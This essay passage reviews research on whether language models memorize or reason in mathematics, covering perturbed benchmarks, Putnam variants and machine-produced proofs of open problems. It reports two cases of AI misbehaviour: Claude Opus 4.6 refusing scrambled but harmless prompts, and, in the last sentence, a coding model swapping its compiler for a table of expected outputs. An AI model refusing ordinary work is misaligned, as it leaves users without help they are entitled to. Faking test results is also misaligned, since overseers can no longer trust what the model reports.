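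In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions. They reported that 15 small open models scored an average of 7.7 points lower on the altered questions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment with the same models and found an average drop of 5.4 points. The two studies differed most on Gemma-7B, which lost 24 points in the first and 0.3 in the second. Phi-2 still lost 20 points in the second study. Scores varied by about three points from one altered set to another, so many of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

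In *GSM-SEM* (2026), nine models averaged 89.9% on the original 100 questions, 87.6% on paraphrases and 86.2% on GSM-Symbolic. Their scores fell further when the changes altered the question's meaning more.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the numbers and answers of AIME problems but scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing them in a zigzag. Each prompt explained how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two of the open models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts.

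Much of this measures how well models decode text. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. A small drop also doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that decodes the text correctly recovers the original problem and could then recall its answer.

Changing a problem so that its answer changes is a stricter test, but a shortcut may still work if only the numbers change. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore adds hard changes, which look slight but require a different solution method. A poor score on these can mean that the model relied on a shortcut or that the new problems are more difficult.

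Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to keep the method the same while changing the answer. They altered all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 in two ways. One replaces the names of variables, for instance with meaningless strings of letters. The other changes the setting but preserves the plan of the proof. In one original problem, a buoy consists of two cones and a cylinder, and the solver has to find the proportions that give the largest volume for a fixed surface. In the new version there is only one cone, so the same steps lead to a different answer. These are some of the results, in per cent:

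| Model | Original | Meaningless names | New setting | Share of the score lost in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 21.4 | 13.8 | 48 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 19 |

Hao and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness is carrying a proof plan into a new setting, and that stronger models haven't overcome it. Stronger models lose more points, but they start from higher scores, and the strongest models in the table lose a smaller share of their original score.

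The greater difficulty of the new versions explains part of the drop in scores. A language model compared the two versions of each problem without being told which was the original, and rated 487 of the new ones harder and 27 easier. On the 537 pairs it rated equally hard, the average score across 18 models fell by about a sixth, from 21.5% to 18.1%, compared with a fall of about a third on all problems.

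Another experiment suggests that the two kinds of failure differ. Hao and colleagues took problems that a model had solved in their original form but not in the altered version, and gave the model the beginning of an expert's solution. This helped significantly when only the names had changed, but not when the setting had changed.

Researchers rarely give the same altered test to successive generations of models, so it is hard to say how the drops have changed over time. When only the names, numbers or wording change, the losses seem to have shrunk. Several small models from 2023 and 2024 lost between 7 and 20 points on GSM-Symbolic, while the nine models in the 2026 study lost fewer than 4 on average. A new setting still causes larger losses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model than those in the table, fell from 57% to 33% on a sample of 76 Putnam problems. None of these studies covers the models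 that solved open problems in autumn 2026.

### Problems without a known answer

A question written after a model's training can't be in its training data. *EternalMath* (2026) creates problems from recent mathematical papers, and reports that models did almost as well on problems from papers published after their training data ended as on those from earlier papers. Open problems are a stricter test, because nobody has an answer that could have leaked.

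On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

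The Xena Project (November 2026) notes in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the manuscripts (some 325) came with proof code that a computer can check. The check confirms that every step follows from the ones before. This matters because a model could guess the answer to a yes/no problem half the time, but it has practically no chance of guessing a long proof.

A table of answers can't explain these results. A few of the problems might have had solutions in overlooked papers, but not hundreds of them. The failures on the other 91% aren't evidence of memorization either, since mathematicians hadn't solved those problems.

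The results are compatible with a large store of reusable methods. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 450 gigabytes, enough for a vast number of theorems, proof techniques and rules about when to try them. It could solve a new problem by combining techniques that each appear in its training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for school mathematics. A model that has seen three questions of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, but after seeing 10,000 it can answer the next by "muscle memory" without having stored that answer.

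Such a store doesn't need a new entry for each new problem, so it isn't a memorizing program in the sense of the break-even calculation. Its generality depends on how widely its methods apply. Judging that requires knowing how closely each proof resembles earlier ones, not just how many problems were solved. The Putnam results suggest that models in 2025 often failed to transfer a method even to a closely related setting.

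A model that has general methods may not use them on a given test. For example, one coding model replaced its real compiler with a table of expected outputs.
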